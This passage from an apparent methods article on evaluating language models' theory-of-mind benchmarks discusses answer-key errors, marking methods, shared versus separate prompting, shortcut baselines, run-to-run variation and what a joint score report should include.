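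These errors are especially damaging for easy-hard pairs, because an evaluator would naturally use the questions that don't require theory of mind as the easy ones. If 32% of those have a wrong answer in the key, a perfect reasoner would get every hard question right but seem to fail 32% of the easy ones. Its joint score would be 68%, and every failed pair would look like the inconsistency that pairing is meant to reveal. It is worth reading a sample of such pairs before drawing conclusions about the model.

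HI-TOM has a similar problem. It includes each question in two prompt formats, and You and colleagues found that the answer key differs between formats for 138 of the 600 questions. None of these are zeroth- or first-order questions, but 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions are affected. A model that gives the same answer in both formats can score at most 77% on fourth-order questions, averaged over the two formats. Part of the steep fall in scores at higher orders might therefore come from the inconsistent answer key.

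Some mistakes don't change the correct answer but make a joint score harder to interpret. The audit found that 21 of the 100 ToMi stories had the wrong type label, such as a false-belief story labeled as true-belief, and 45 had inconsistent labels for the characters' roles. A breakdown by type of story or character would put some results in the wrong group.

Studies such as *TimeToM* (2024) use a corrected version of ToMi that fixes the second-order answers and specifies which room each container is in, which the original stories can leave unclear. The original program still produces the old errors, so researchers need to report which version they used.

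Checking every question by hand is slow. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flag suspicious questions by using many models' answers to estimate each model's ability and how each question behaves. Of the questions they flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer in the key, compared with 3% of the rest.

Evaluators still need to read the flagged questions before deleting them. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key may be wrong, but the strong models may also have a real weakness. GPT-4 did worse than an older model on Adv-CSFB's moved-object stories with transparent containers, and nobody has suggested that the key was wrong. Deleting such questions automatically would remove some of the best evidence a joint score can provide.

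An evaluator who has to remove a question should remove it for every model. Chung and colleagues removed 50 BigToM questions this way, all with stories that left out an event the answer depended on. For a joint score, dropping the question's whole set is usually better than keeping the rest of it, because the remaining questions would make an easier set than the complete ones.

### Right answers marked wrong

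ToMi's marking program accepts only an exact match with the expected word. The auditors found that about 30% of the answers it marked wrong gave a correct but less specific location, such as the room instead of the container. The questions didn't specify how precise the location should be.

Correcting the answer key and the marking raised GPT-4's average on ToMi from 70% to 85%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 68% to 81%, and ChatGPT from 67% to 73%, so Llama's lead over ChatGPT grew from one point to eight. The auditors don't give story-level scores for ToMi, but if a model's six answers about a story were independent, a rise in its average from 70% to 85% would raise its joint score from 12% to 38%.

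FauxPas-EAI uses a looser method, which counts how many characters would have to change to turn the model's answer into the expected one. This can reject a good paraphrase and accept a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the right one. When the auditors had GPT-4o mark the answers, its marks matched those of human markers more closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the character count.

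However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a model's accuracy as a marker can change with the wording of its instructions. Even small error rates matter, because one wrongly rejected answer fails the whole set. If a marker wrongly rejects 5% of right answers at random, a perfect model will pass only about 81% of four-question sets. Evaluators should have people check a sample of the marking, including answers marked right.

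Some outputs can't be marked because the model refuses or ignores the required format. In one stage of *OmniToM* (2026), 14.4% of outputs from the small model Qwen3 8B were unusable, while several other models had none. If unusable answers fell at random, a model with that rate could complete at most 54% of four-question sets. Counting them as failures is reasonable, since a user couldn't use them either, but a low joint score would then partly reflect trouble with the format. Reports should therefore give the share of unusable answers alongside the score.

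### Separate or shared prompting

The auditors removed four faulty stories from FauxPas-EAI and tested five models on the other 40 in two ways. In separate prompting, each prompt contained the story and one question. In shared prompting, it also contained the earlier questions about the story and the model's answers to them. The approximate counts below are converted from the paper's rounded percentages for three groups of stories.

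| | Right answers out of 160, separate | Right answers out of 160, shared | Complete stories out of 40, separate | Complete stories out of 40, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 133 | 144 | 16 | 27 |
| o1-preview | 114 | 122 | 16 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 123 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 102 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-3 | 94 | 101 | 5 | 8 |

GPT-4's joint score rose from 40% to about 68%, probably not by luck. Even if shared prompting had made it fail four stories it had passed before, it would have newly passed 15 others. If the type of prompting made no difference, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

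With separate prompting, GPT-4 made about 27 mistakes in the 24 stories it failed, so at least 21 of those stories had exactly one mistake. With shared prompting, it made about 11 fewer mistakes and completed 11 more stories. The gain may have come from one awkward question per story, which would produce this pattern.

The most obvious possible source of GPT-4's gain is the identification question on control stories, which have no tactless remark to identify. A model that has its own "no" to the detection question in the message history can more easily answer that there was no such remark. Message history helped ChatGPT with this question in the 2023 test by Shapira and colleagues. The auditors don't publish scores for each question, so this explanation is still a guess.

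They argue that separate prompting is unfair to models, because people read the story once and answer all the questions in order. This argument is convincing for the identification question, because children never have to answer it after a "no".

But keeping earlier answers visible can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. On the 18 clinical stories, ChatGPT got 57 of the 72 questions right under both kinds of prompting, yet the number of stories with every answer right rose from four to seven with shared prompting. Its joint score rose because it made the same number of mistakes in fewer stories. Shared prompting can have this effect because earlier answers influence later ones. A model that wrongly says "yes" about a control story may go on to invent a tactless remark to match, while a correct "no" makes that mistake less likely.

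Both explanations are probably right for some questions, and the effect of shared prompting varies too much for a standard correction. With shared prompting, o1-preview gave about eight more right answers, but the number of stories it completed did not rise. On the corrected ToMi stories, shared prompting raised ChatGPT's average from 73% to 84% but lowered GPT-4's from 85% to 82%.

Asking the easy and hard questions in separate prompts is better for testing whether a model has an ability. Each answer is then a separate piece of evidence, and the easy question can't act as a hint for the hard one, as reminders did in SimpleToM. Consistency scores like ConsisEval's also depend on separate prompting.

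Shared prompting is better for comparing a model with people who answered the questions in one sitting, or for predicting how a model will behave in a long conversation. The report then also has to give the order of the questions, because a model that answers the hard question first gets no help from the easy one.

Evaluators who have the resources should do both. They could also try showing the earlier questions without the model's answers. If GPT-4 still completed about 27 stories, the extra context would explain its gain, whereas a drop back to 16 would mean it had been relying on its own earlier answers.

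### Simple rules as baselines

The constant-answer baseline has to use the same sets and the same all-or-nothing marking as the models. The published FauxPas-EAI baseline of 30% by story covers all 44 stories, so it isn't properly comparable with GPT-4's results on the 40 cleaned stories.

A program that repeats one answer is also a very weak baseline. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to look at a small sample of questions and suggest rules that might answer them without real reasoning. They then tested each rule on other questions from the same benchmark and counted it as a plausible shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points. Using these results and a check for giveaway wording, they flagged four of the eight benchmarks they examined, including ToMi, FANToM and HI-TOM.

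On HI-TOM, a rule that answers with the object's location when the first named character left got 95% of the questions right, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The researchers must have used a cleaner copy of the questions than the one with two conflicting keys. The rule would still score well under joint scoring. Each story has five questions, so with 5% of answers wrong, it would get every question right in at least 75% of the stories.

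You et al. explain why such rules work: in 85% of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual location. They wrote new stories in which each added mind depends on a different event, along with control questions that allow a simpler route. In a small pilot, people got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right but only 6.7% of the questions without a simpler route. Participants couldn't reread the stories, so memory probably lowered their scores, but it affected both kinds of question.

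Asking a model for possible shortcuts takes very little effort, and designers can do it before they publish a benchmark. If a simple rule gets a high joint score, the pairs or stories need changing. If the benchmark is already in use, the rule's score should at least be reported.

### Variation between runs

The audit tested each model once per condition. It set the randomness to zero for every model except o1-preview, which ran at its default setting of 1. A difference of two or three stories in o1-preview's score could therefore be due to chance.

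If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of a story's four questions right, it will get all four right on about 26 of 40 stories on average, but a single run could easily give 23 or 29. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reduced this noise by giving each model a faux pas test ten times in each language. GPT-4 earned 92% of the available points, compared with 95% for neurotypical adults. These scores total the points across questions, so they don't show how often GPT-4 got a whole story right.

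For a joint score, evaluators should mark each run separately and then average the results. Taking the most common answer to each question first would instead measure how well the model does with voting across runs. Reporting how many sets the model passed on every run also helps, because a model that passes the same 20 stories each time is more predictable than one that passes a different 20 each time.

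Setting the randomness to zero doesn't remove every source of variation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the testing software. The choice of provider, the company running the model, changed scores the most. A report of a score should therefore name the exact model version, the provider and the settings.

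### Sets of different sizes

Joint scores are hard to interpret when some sets have more questions than others. In *CogToM* (2026), each scene has one to five questions with four options each. A model that guesses passes 25% of the one-question scenes and 0.1% of the five-question ones.

A model's overall joint score therefore depends largely on how many short scenes the benchmark contains. If a later edition adds more, every model will seem to have improved. CogToM has the same number of questions within each type of task, so reporting a joint score for each task would solve most of the problem. In other benchmarks, evaluators can group the sets by size.

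### Exposure in training

A model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Shapira and colleagues tried to check for this by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on random samples from SocialIQa's public set and from a second test set that its creators had kept secret. They found no significant difference between the two sets, but called the result inconclusive, partly because the models could have learned from similar examples without seeing the test itself.

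Land and Bikel treat agreement with wrong answers in a test's answer key as a possible sign that a model has seen the test or that its developers have optimised for it too closely. A model that scored well above the perfect reasoner's 92% by question or 76% by story on the audited ToMi stories must be reproducing the key's mistakes. The stories were new, so the model couldn't have memorised them, but it could have learned the faulty pattern from older ToMi stories.

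Training on similar questions can raise a score without improving the skill being tested. Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, another benchmark they had flagged for shortcuts. Its accuracy on new ExploreToM questions rose from 49.5% to 96.4%, while its accuracy on HI-TOM fell from 38.5% to 32.5%. Requiring the model to answer every question in a set correctly wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a model that is right 96% of the time will pass most sets.

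### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a joint score. The example, ChatGPT's 2023 result on the ten clinical faux pas stories, is small and old but has unusually complete figures.

| What to report | ChatGPT on ten faux pas stories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on each question type | Detection 60%, identification 70%, comprehension 100%, false belief 70% |
| Average accuracy | 75% |
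| Joint score | 30% |
| Independence prediction | 29% |
| Constant-answer baseline | 25% by question and 0% by story for a program that always says "yes" |
| Human score on the same sets | 82%, the average for children aged 9 to 11, who took the test under the clinical procedure |
| Number of sets | 10 stories with four questions each |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for the joint score |
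| Prompting | Shared, on the ChatGPT website, with earlier answers visible |
| Runs and settings | One run with the website's default settings |
| Key and marking | Two researchers marked the answers and settled disagreements; the 2025 audit later dropped two of the 20 clinical stories, counting controls |
| Possible exposure | The stories had been in print since 1999 |
| Matched controls | 9 of 10 control stories complete |

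The interval for ChatGPT's joint score is very wide, but its upper end of 60% is well below the children's 82%. GPT-3 also completed three of the ten stories, but it answered each question without seeing its earlier answers. The tie therefore doesn't show that the two models were equally good at recognising a faux pas.
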